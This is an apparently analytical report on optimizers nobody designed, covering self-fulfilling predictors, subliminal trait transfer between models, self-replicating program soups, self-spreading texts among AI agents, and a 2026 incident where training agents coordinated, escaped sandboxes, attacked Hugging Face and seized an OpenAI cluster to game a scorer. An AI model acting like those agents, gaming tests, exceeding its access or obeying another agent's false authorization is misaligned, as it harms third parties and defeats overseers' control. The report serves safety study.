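A predictor can also drift into a self-fulfilling answer without any reward for causing it. Vanessa Kosoy gave a small model of this in the same comments. In each round a program announces A or B, choosing at random according to its current estimate of how likely each is. If it announces A, then A happens 99 times in 100 and B once. If it announces B, B always happens. The program knows nothing of its own influence and treats the results like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. When it gives B a probability of q, the real frequency of B is

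q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.99q.

This is larger than q unless q is already 1, so the estimate rises until the program always announces B and B always happens.

Kosoy's argument shows where the program ends up but not how long it takes to get there. If the program relearns from the latest large batch of results each time, its distance from certainty shrinks by 1 percent per batch and halves after 69 batches. If it averages over its whole history, as in the original model, each new result counts for less than the one before. Halving the distance then takes about 2^100 times as many rounds as have already passed, so it will never happen in practice. If the influence were stronger, so that announcing A brought about B half the time, four times as many rounds would be enough.

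Ordinary use can have a similar effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell's follow-up from November 2019, describes operators who keep asking the same question of a predictor that takes its own latest answer into account. The answer changes each time until they reach one that stays the same. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could do the same, even if neither has any knowledge of itself. Demski's example is a person who often does what the machine predicts, to the extent that they understand how. The person becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the person becomes more regular still. Together they form an optimizer by this report's definition, because if something pushes either of them off the pattern for a while, the pair will drift back to it.

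Statisticians study the general phenomenon as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a repeating cycle in which somebody fits a model to data and using the model then changes the data. In a self-defeating version familiar to banks, customers rearrange their finances to suit the program that scores their credit.

A more worrying version could occur in medicine. Suppose a model correctly finds that patients with a certain sign tend to die early, and doctors therefore stop giving them a gruelling treatment that would have helped. More of these patients die, and the model appears as accurate as before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) mathematically describes a set of models whose use harms a group of patients, even though they still separate high risks from low ones well. It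 also proves that a model whose stated probabilities are right both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions, because it changed nothing. So a hospital that checks only whether its model remains accurate can miss the harm.

These feedback loops favour predictable outcomes, which may be harmful or merely dull. Most of them are weak optimizers that people could stop by ignoring the forecasts, but a single forecast could start something harder to stop. If an AI that governments trust predicts that a rival will have autonomous weapons within two years, those governments may decide to build their own first. Some researchers have proposed oracles that make self-fulfilling answers less likely, which a later section covers.

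### Outputs that become training data

A forecasting model learns from results that its own forecasts have influenced. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that language models can be in the same position, because updating a model that learns from its own output also changes what it will learn from next. More commonly, developers train one model on another's text. They routinely do this to teach a cheap model to imitate an expensive one, which they call distillation. Any boxed AI that outputs text can therefore produce training data for another model.

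In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that data generated by a model can transmit a trait that nobody could see in the data. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only the answers that contained nothing but properly formatted numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on these answers, it named the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than it had before this training. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through problems step by step. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed between 23 and 38 percent of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 examples.

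In these experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Evans, one of the researchers, compares the numbers to a fingerprint. A change in the teacher's animal preference slightly changes the numbers it produces, and a student with the same starting weights partly recreates that preference when it learns to produce those numbers.

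A short calculation shows why. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d, its outputs differ by about Jd. One small training step towards those outputs, with squared error as the measure, changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is

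dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the training examples are about, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, sideways. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for sufficiently small steps. It assumes a shared starting point, because in a different network the same change to the weights would do something else.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation than full training because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to them. A number called the rank limits how complicated the correction can be. Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. The table gives the percentages for students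 of a wolf-loving teacher. All the students trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions, but Nief and colleagues varied the instructions during the test.

| LoRA rank | Standard instructions | No instructions | ChatGPT's name in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 15.5 |

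The effect peaks at an intermediate rank and mostly disappears when the instructions change. It reached 97.9 percent when both training and testing used the ChatGPT instructions. It never appeared for dolphins, and it vanished for every animal when training adjusted all the weights. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile quirk of one training method and an unreliable way of transmitting behaviour.

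*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training, but it offers a mechanism. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The shift has an understandable part, the love of cats, and a part peculiar to the model, which alters its numbers. Filtering the data removes only the understandable part. This also explains why the effect transfers poorly between different base models. Shifts taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

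The fragility is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is common in the services through which companies adapt models for their customers. Cloud and colleagues also got strong, consistent results through OpenAI's training service, although OpenAI doesn't disclose what method that service uses.

In 2026, Vo and colleagues extended the effect to chains of models, training each generation on numbers produced by the one before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent, while the untouched model never did so in 300 attempts. They chose two of the three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so an average chain might pass on less of the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of 30 favourite colours, reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

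A model can also pick up another model's preferences from its grades alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, which a judge model with a favourite animal then graded. The students saw only the grades. In 17 of 48 settings, their preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal, but only slightly. A typical shift changed the relative odds of two animal names by about 7 percent, and in several settings the students still named the same animals as before. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge belonged to a different model family. They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those dispositions appeared in the students' answers.

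All these experiments begin with a teacher that already has the trait. An AI with no aims would have none to pass on, so this route can't create an optimizer from nothing. It could let an existing one out of the box if the owners wrongly believe the AI has no aims, and that belief is hard to check. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but they still had the trait. The researchers measured how the students' internal activity differed from the original model's and added that difference to the original, which then mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of its answers under the same conditions. A disposition that never shows up in tests could pass in the same way, through innocuous-looking numbers, to a model that works outside the box. Cloud and colleagues also used a broadly misaligned teacher, which gave harmful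 answers on many subjects, and its students picked up the same tendency from its filtered numbers. Still, nobody in these experiments tested whether a teacher that pursues a goal across many steps has students that pursue it too.

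## Can an optimizer arise that nobody designed?

Selection, unlike training on another model's text, can create an optimizer where none existed. It produced trees and immune systems without a designer, and in principle it could act on any program, text or microbe that leaves a box.

Natural selection requires three conditions. Something must make copies of itself, or get others to copy it. The copies must vary in ways that their own copies inherit. And some variants must be better than others at getting copied.

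Suppose there are two variants, A and B. In each round every A leaves a copies and every B leaves b. If p is the share of A, its share one round later is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of A to B by a/b. If A leaves 10 percent more copies than B and starts as one in a million, it makes up half the population after about 145 rounds, and after another 145 only one in a million is a B. Even if nobody intends this, the population meets this report's definition of an optimizer, because from almost any starting mixture it moves towards the variants that copy best, and it does so again if somebody removes most of them. When a equals b, p′ equals p, and the population grows but its mixture stays the same.

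Copying also has to be accurate. If only a fraction Q of A's copies are correct, A's share grows only while aQ is greater than b. A 10 percent advantage disappears once one copy in eleven is faulty.

The simulation check is poorly suited to this problem with a boxed AI. The engineers can examine the text or organism that leaves the box, but selection acts on its descendants, which may differ from it in exactly the ways that help them spread.

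### A worm that spread without adapting

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The facts here come from *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit upheld his conviction. Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, and meant the worm to spread widely without disturbing anyone. Before copying itself, it checked whether the computer already had a copy. Programmers could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and Morris expected these shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear away the extra copies.

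Morris released the worm on 2 November, and it reinfected machines much faster than planned, causing many to crash. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. The internet then had over 60,000 computers (Spafford 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). The worm reached thousands of them and disrupted connections for many days (Spafford, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*).

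A simple model shows how little the one-in-seven rule could do. Suppose nearly every computer has the worm, each copy tries k computers a day, and each computer shuts down every T days. The number of copies N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = N(k/7 − 1/T).

With T = 10, the copies multiply without limit once each makes more than 0.7 attempts a day. If Morris had chosen one in seventy, the threshold would have been seven attempts a day.

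The worm made far more copies of itself than Morris intended, but the copies never got better at breaking in. Each ran the program he had written, with the same four ways of getting into a machine. The worm returned to machines after a restart, which is some reason to call it an optimizer in this report's sense, but Morris had designed that persistence. Once programmers closed the holes, no variant could get in another way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that adapts to each target, but its makers built that ability into it.

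### Self-copying programs in a random soup

Morris started with a program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether such programs would appear without anyone writing one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In their language, BFF, ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions. Two copy a byte, and the others move the program's reading and writing positions, raise or lower a byte by one, or form loops.

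In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte program, ran it for a limited number of steps and split the result back into two halves. Programs and data shared memory, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. Nothing rewarded a program for copying itself or for anything else.

A self-replicator in this soup is a program S that turns its partner F, whatever F contains, into another S:

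S + F → S + S.

One program that emerged was a loop that copied a byte to its partner, moved to the next byte and repeated. It wrote its copies backwards, but they still worked because the part that did the copying was a palindrome.

To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

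| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with some random mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random programs, with some random mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs show that the starting soup rarely contained a replicator that went on to take over. The hand-written replicator often died out, partly because it ran second in half its pairings and the program that ran first could destroy it. Replicators arose in the runs without mutation, so programs rewriting one another were enough to produce them.

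These replicators also adapted. In one run, traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355 and could not handle zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over. Tierra, an older system by Thomas Ray, shows adaptation more clearly, although Ray started it with a hand-written replicator. The copies competed for memory and computing time, and according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), they developed parasitism and symbiosis.

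Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Some of the same team have since weakened that claim in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), using a new test that detects a single replicator before it takes over. The soup produced a replicator after five million programs on average, while generating programs completely at random took 29 million. But random generation took only 450,000 programs when the researchers drew half of the bytes from the ten instructions.

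This result depends on the tuning. Knierim and colleagues also tried repeatedly altering existing programs, giving each byte a 1 in 200 chance of changing. This took 950 million programs when all 256 byte values were equally likely, but 1.9 million with their best mixture of values. Chance alone therefore works better than interaction only if somebody who knows the language first chooses the mixture. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, since programs that never interact can't overwrite one another.

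The language matters even more. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program. About 512 of 131,072 random programs begin with that byte, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write had 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant they made for the purpose. No replicators arose on their own in billions of executions, although those added by hand often took over. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance once in 2^200 attempts, and although many sequences might work, there were evidently too few for one to appear.

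These experiments show that an optimizer can arise in a computer without anybody designing it or setting it a goal. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere. In the soup, every program can overwrite its neighbour, which ordinary operating systems prevent. A boxed AI's text is more likely to be copied by people and other language models, which constantly pass on text.

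### Loops that feed on their own output

The forum post *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* describes a hypothetical company whose language model behaves as intended 99.999 percent of the time. Customers run the model in loops, where each output becomes part of the next prompt. Occasionally the model produces text it shouldn't. Usually it recognizes the problem on the next pass and refuses to continue. Very rarely, the text makes the model produce similar text on the next pass and every pass after that. A later section calculates how rare this is.

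Write M(x) for the model's output when it reads the text x. The loop is stuck when

M(x) ≈ x,

just as the operators in the previous section got stuck when they kept questioning a predictor until its answer stopped changing. If slightly different texts also lead back to x, the loop recovers from small disturbances. But selection hasn't started, because the loop only persists and nothing competes with it.

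The missing copying appears in the post's next step, when one of the stuck loops generates the idea of using its access to other software to start new loops with the same prompt. The model's wording varies slightly each time, so the new loops differ, and those that start the most loops become the most common.

One commenter compared a self-copying pattern to cancer and thought it would also kill its host. Every loop costs money, so the copies would use up the customer's budget without doing the job, and the system would shut down. Another asked how the customer would notice. A pattern that copied itself but still delivered useful work could last much longer, as HIV can live in a person for years before making them ill.

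Both are right about different loops. Suppose the loops double every hour, starting from one, and the customer has paid for a million loop-hours. The money runs out after about 20 hours, and someone will investigate. A loop that took 1 percent of the computing and did its work could continue as long as the customer kept paying. Budgets therefore eliminate the loops that use the most computing first, which selects for loops that use little.

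A loop confined to one account ends when that account does. To last longer, the pattern must spread to other accounts, and if each account passes it to fewer than one other on average, it eventually dies out, however well the loops do within each account. One commenter suggested that the pattern could spread by email to an AI already running at the other end. Another objected that the message would have to contain a complete AI, or enough references to assemble one, but it wouldn't, because the recipient is already an AI. A virus can be small for a similar reason, since the cell it enters does the copying.

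The post is a thought experiment. Its weakest step is the one from a loop that persists to a loop that copies itself, because a loop can be stuck on an error for a very long time without starting another loop.

### Personas that people pass on

In 2025, people did the copying themselves. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes how users came to believe they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot. Adele Lopez, who wrote it after reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, calls these characters spiral personas, after a symbol they often use. Many users posted the chatbot's manifestos online with its encouragement. They also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, and "spores", records from which a particular persona could be restored. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.

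Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the beginning of April. Cases became rarer in August, probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in which most of them had begun. OpenAI restored it within days, after users campaigned for it. Lopez's findings are good evidence of spread, though they come from one person's reading of public posts and omit people who kept their personas private. The August decline suggests that the pattern relied heavily on one model and had not adapted well to others.

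One commenter objected that the comparison with parasites left out the users' reasons. Many of them seem to have believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble, and anyone who believed that might post strange texts on Reddit. The commenter compared the account to a description of Christianity as a kind of text that infects people, with no mention of what Christians believe. Another reader replied that the texts spread the same way whether or not their claims are true. The first commenter answered that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people share them.

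The two positions are compatible. In the formula for selection, users' beliefs help determine a and b, the numbers of copies that different texts leave. If those numbers differ and the differences are inherited, selection follows, whatever caused the differences. The critic is right that something has to determine the numbers, and Lopez didn't measure them.

Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that selection acts on the pattern of text, and that the persona is a symptom of that pattern. A persona could sincerely want friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. If selection is at work, Douglas expects different strains for different routes of transmission. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship should do its user little harm, because it needs that user to keep talking. One that spreads through the training data of future models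 can do more harm and still spread, since the user only has to upload the text once. Douglas also wrote that strong selection would be unlikely if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026. That date has come, and repeating Lopez's survey would test the prediction.

Such a survey would have to be careful about treating similarity between personas as evidence of selection. Lopez observed that personas with the same themes, such as consciousness and recursion, seemed to arise independently, and some users were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. Selection could produce this similarity, but so could the models' tendencies. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked a model for self-spreading texts. They found that most of the usual themes were about as common in its first attempts as in texts that had come through many rounds of selection.

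### Texts that agents pass to each other

*Mind Viruses* mainly concerns AI agents, which are language models that use tools and exchange messages. The researchers deliberately developed texts that would make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on, so the spread was not accidental, but it shows how agents respond to such texts. If an agent passes a text on with probability p at each meeting, the text spreads exponentially only when agents have more than 1/p meetings on average. For some texts, p stayed fairly constant over many hops.

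Other texts changed as agents passed them on. One began as praise of America's technological dominance and became, several agents later, a remark about the software the agents ran on. An appeal for AI rights lost its demand for rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. These texts still spread about as well as before, although their original message had faded. Each agent retold the idea in its own words and tended to make it more acceptable to agents like itself.

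This comes closer to selection than anything the Morris worm did. The copies vary, later copies inherit the changes, and what agents will accept affects which versions survive. But Papadopoulos and colleagues report only some evidence of adaptation, from their longer runs. The changes they describe also made the texts milder. Texts that survive by losing their harmful content become less dangerous, but nobody can count on selection always having that effect.

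*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that texts spread widely among newer models. In simulated groups of 30 agents, three starting texts eventually reached 90 to 100 percent of agents running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60 to 80 percent of those running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents often kept the goal but reworded the instruction to spread it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 for the goal alone and 0.71 for the complete text. This variation was mostly damage of the kind that lowers Q in the earlier formula.

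Spread also depends on the agents and their owners' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the texts in *Mind Viruses* that told agents to take an action, such as deleting files, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, and warned agents often talked infected ones out of the idea. Such a warning would probably work less well against a pattern that nobody had recognized.

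Outside the laboratory, the best place to look has been Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents there over nine days and reported that they formed organized religions and tribal identities within three to five days. Humans may have helped such ideas evolve. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced the much-discussed talk of AI consciousness to agents that showed clear signs of human influence. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading texts on Moltbook but no evidence that any had been very successful.

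Moltbook did have a mechanism that could favour some texts over others. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their posts then drifted away from the character their owners had given them. This shows that agents responded to rewards, but not that the rewarded texts were copied more. Most conversations were too short for that. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that in threads agents had started without human influence, activity halved every 0.72 levels of reply. At that rate, about 6 percent of the activity remains after three levels, so there are very few replies for selection to act on.

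## What have real systems done that their designers did not foresee?

Most stories about AI systems that surprised researchers support Gao's argument less than they seem to. In the usual story, people build an optimizer on purpose, and it reaches its target through an action they didn't foresee. Gao's accident needs an unforeseen optimizer, a process that steers its surroundings although nobody meant to start one. The pump controller is an intermediate case, because the engineers knew they had installed a controller but didn't know what it was steering towards. To tell an unforeseen action from an unforeseen optimizer, it helps to ask what would keep pushing towards the same outcome if somebody interfered, and who built it.

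### Search that used whatever was in the room

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, measured each circuit's output and bred new circuits from the best ones. The score was

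a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 measurements, and k is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target of 25,000 cycles a second. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell included a to reward early circuits for producing some output, even if it was only noise.

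Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, and the signal was steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had foreseen interference from the British mains, which hum at 50 cycles a second, and had limited the score of any circuit with a frequency of 60 cycles a second or less. He had not foreseen the radio signals.

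Other circuits relied on nearby laboratory equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as part of the circuit. Others stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When the researchers simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the surroundings they think matter. Checking a design in simulation has the same weakness, because the check would leave out conditions nobody thought to include, such as the soldering iron.

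The radio was an unforeseen action, not an unforeseen optimizer. The optimizer was the evolutionary search, which Layzell built and which stopped when he stopped it. The circuit amplified a signal but did nothing to preserve it, so switching off the computers would have silenced it. The circuit that depended on the soldering iron had something like a hidden trigger, but the trigger made it break down, which is a milder failure than starting to optimize.

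An evolved game player unexpectedly won games by crashing its opponents' software. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on a board without edges. One entry, a neural network trained by artificial evolution, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. A board 100,000 squares on a side, for example, has ten billion squares, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997, even at one byte each. Joel Lehman and colleagues retell the case in a 2020 collection of surprises from artificial evolution.

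The search kept networks that made distant moves because they won more often. The networks did not need to represent memory or crashes. This supports Gao's point that harm can occur without a motive, but again no new optimizer appeared. The crashed programs did nothing further, and the student had set up the search that found the trick.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to that collection and covers machine learning more widely. It contains 26 accounts from the work of over 100 researchers, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. One system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. Others got round human oversight in tasks that involved handling physical objects. Some of the surprises were welcome. In 2016 AlphaGo made a type of move on the fifth line of the board that convention allowed only on the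 third or fourth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind had built it to win, so only the way it did so was unforeseen.

Dharna and colleagues also argue that the tendency to satisfy only the letter of a task persists in foundation models, the large models trained on data from across the internet, and that these models' abilities can "supercharge" it. Lists of surprises are good evidence that the behaviour has continued in newer systems, but they can't establish how common it is, because researchers remember the surprises and forget the ordinary runs. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, so the researchers who reported these surprises were generally studying something else at the time.

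A more capable system can use more channels. Layzell's circuits had ten transistors, some switches and any radio signals they could pick up. A language model that can write and run programs can use any software it can connect to, including software that gives it access to other models.

### Agents that found each other

This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The main sources are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

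OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, but they shared a service for installing software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, although it had written in its reasoning that this was unlikely to work. OpenAI reports that such exchanges often began when an agent stored a file to aid its own memory and other agents found it. Some agents also found ways to reach the internet and told others how. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. A team at the company had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the staff who handled the July failure didn't know how much of it there was.

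OpenAI then resumed a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR explains that some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be used to break in. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks started a new message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

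By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some searching for passwords and some coordinating. They had words for claiming a job, asking everyone to wait and forbidding an action, and they often obeyed these instructions. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another forbade it, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

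Within hours the agents had a general method of producing the right answers without solving the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, running their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtaining some private data. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster before an alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the runs.

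### Civilization or prompt loop?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told this story as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations", each emerging from the ashes of the one before. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, quotes this as typical of an overheated response. Newport, a computer scientist, describes an agent as an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The program prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and adds the result to the next prompt. When the prompt gets too long, the program starts a second loop to handle one step, so a swarm, in Newport's account, is a way of keeping prompts short.

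Newport describes a main program that starts the other loops and collects their results. Many systems that use several agents work this way, but this one was strange because its agents found each other's messages and began to act on them with no program above them assigning the work. OpenAI had started them separately, given them different tasks and meant to keep them apart.

Newport has a better argument against quoting the agents' reasoning as proof of a plot. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes invent a plausible story that has little to do with how they reached the answer, and they were trained on a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines. So an agent's excited writing about meeting its peers is not good evidence of excitement or loyalty. This is a strong objection to Patel's telling, in which, according to the newsletter Contraptions, one agent becomes Philip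 of Macedon and its successor Alexander. It does little to undermine the record of what the agents did, because the messages, the stolen passwords and the code on Hugging Face's servers don't depend on whether the written reasoning was sincere.

The text that agents wrote could also affect what other agents did next. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because that would be real harm outside its task. Another agent then posted permission on the board to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent treated this message as authorization and continued, although nothing else had changed.

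*How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) takes a position between the two. Krishnan writes that the facts fit many stories, including one about an ant colony that keeps its memory in the traces its members leave around them. His simplest explanation is that the models were gullible and inclined to cheat for reward, and that OpenAI ran them without the usual guardrails. OpenAI's later tests support the point about guardrails, since its normal instructions and software for ChatGPT made such break-ins over 100 times less likely. This explanation doesn't make the group less interesting, since ants follow simple rules and respond to chemicals, yet a colony can find food that no single ant would have found.

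### Was the group an optimizer?

Whether the group meets the behavioural definition depends on its target and how it coped with disturbances. Its target was a general way to make the scorer accept cheating, and it kept pursuing that target through several disturbances.

| Date in July | Disturbance | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and erased the messages | Stuck agents started a new board on 8 July |
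| 9 | The founder of the main board neared the end of its run | It passed its findings to an agent with the same task and a larger budget |
| 12 | Many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators | The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force |
| 13 | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents | Agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems |

The group easily survived the loss of its founder, but it nearly ended when it lost most of its members, and METR could not establish why they stopped. The group could still be an optimizer, since any real optimizer has disturbances it can't overcome. The pump controller, for example, would have failed if somebody had cut its power. The recovery after 5 July is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents that started the new board belonged to a fresh set of runs. They may have reinvented the board because each was inclined to, and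 not because a group was recovering.

A sceptic could likewise say that the whole episode created no larger optimizer, because each agent was already an optimizer and agents with the same target don't become a single optimizer by sharing information. Most of the agents did have nearly the same target. METR had AI analysts sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 of them gave an interest in the scorer as a reason.

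But some agents gave up their own goals for the group's. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, so that they could find out how the scorer worked and report back to the others. Coordinators recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so the sacrifice was small, but at least one noted that it was giving up its chance while it still had a very large budget. Another recorded that it had moved away from its original task: "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

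METR also judges that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability could not have reached alone, even with much more time. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall. In an experiment by Anthropic, 45 agents that could talk to each other found 266 software weaknesses while processing 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Agents working separately found 21 while processing 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but about half of its discoveries lay outside the areas that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those areas the two methods did about equally well, so working as a group may help agents choose where to search more than it helps them find weaknesses once they are searching there.

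METR also warns that it used AI agents for much of the reading, and that these tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about and may have exaggerated the coordination. The raw messages show considerable disorder. One agent complained that others were blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. A few agents refused to take part, and some destroyed data to stop a transfer.

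On balance, the group was a real but loose optimizer for about four days, made up of members that were already optimizers. Contraptions, in an essay written with AI assistance, notes that the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organized themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a final goal of their own, since they were still trying to pass a test. The group is therefore weak evidence that an optimizer can appear where there was none, but much better evidence that several known optimizers can combine into one that nobody planned.

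Whether the incident was an accident depends on whose intentions count. OpenAI didn't intend it, but the agents did intend to communicate and to break into systems, and many recorded that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. Their intent makes the incident an escape, unlike Gao's accident. The beginning was more like Gao's case, because an agent that leaves a note for its own use isn't trying to start an organization, and the service that carried the note was one OpenAI had deliberately provided for another purpose.

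### What survived from one run to the next

An agent's memory ends with its run, so whatever continued must have been stored elsewhere, partly on the board. Agents left files, tools and working passwords there, and newcomers could use them within minutes. They also left customs. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, and that mailbox slowly came into use. The first clear case of copying came some eight hours after that, when an agent saw a third mailbox and imitated it within about seven minutes. Its copy collected 124 entries. Customs that agents copy with unequal success meet the conditions for selection, although selection had little time to work in a few days.

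The other part was in the model's weights. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for most of the attack. It believes the habit began as an overextension of training in teamwork. Training had also reinforced the habit of probing the surrounding computer systems for ways to cheat. Erasing the board in July did not change the weights, which helps explain why agents had a new board within days.

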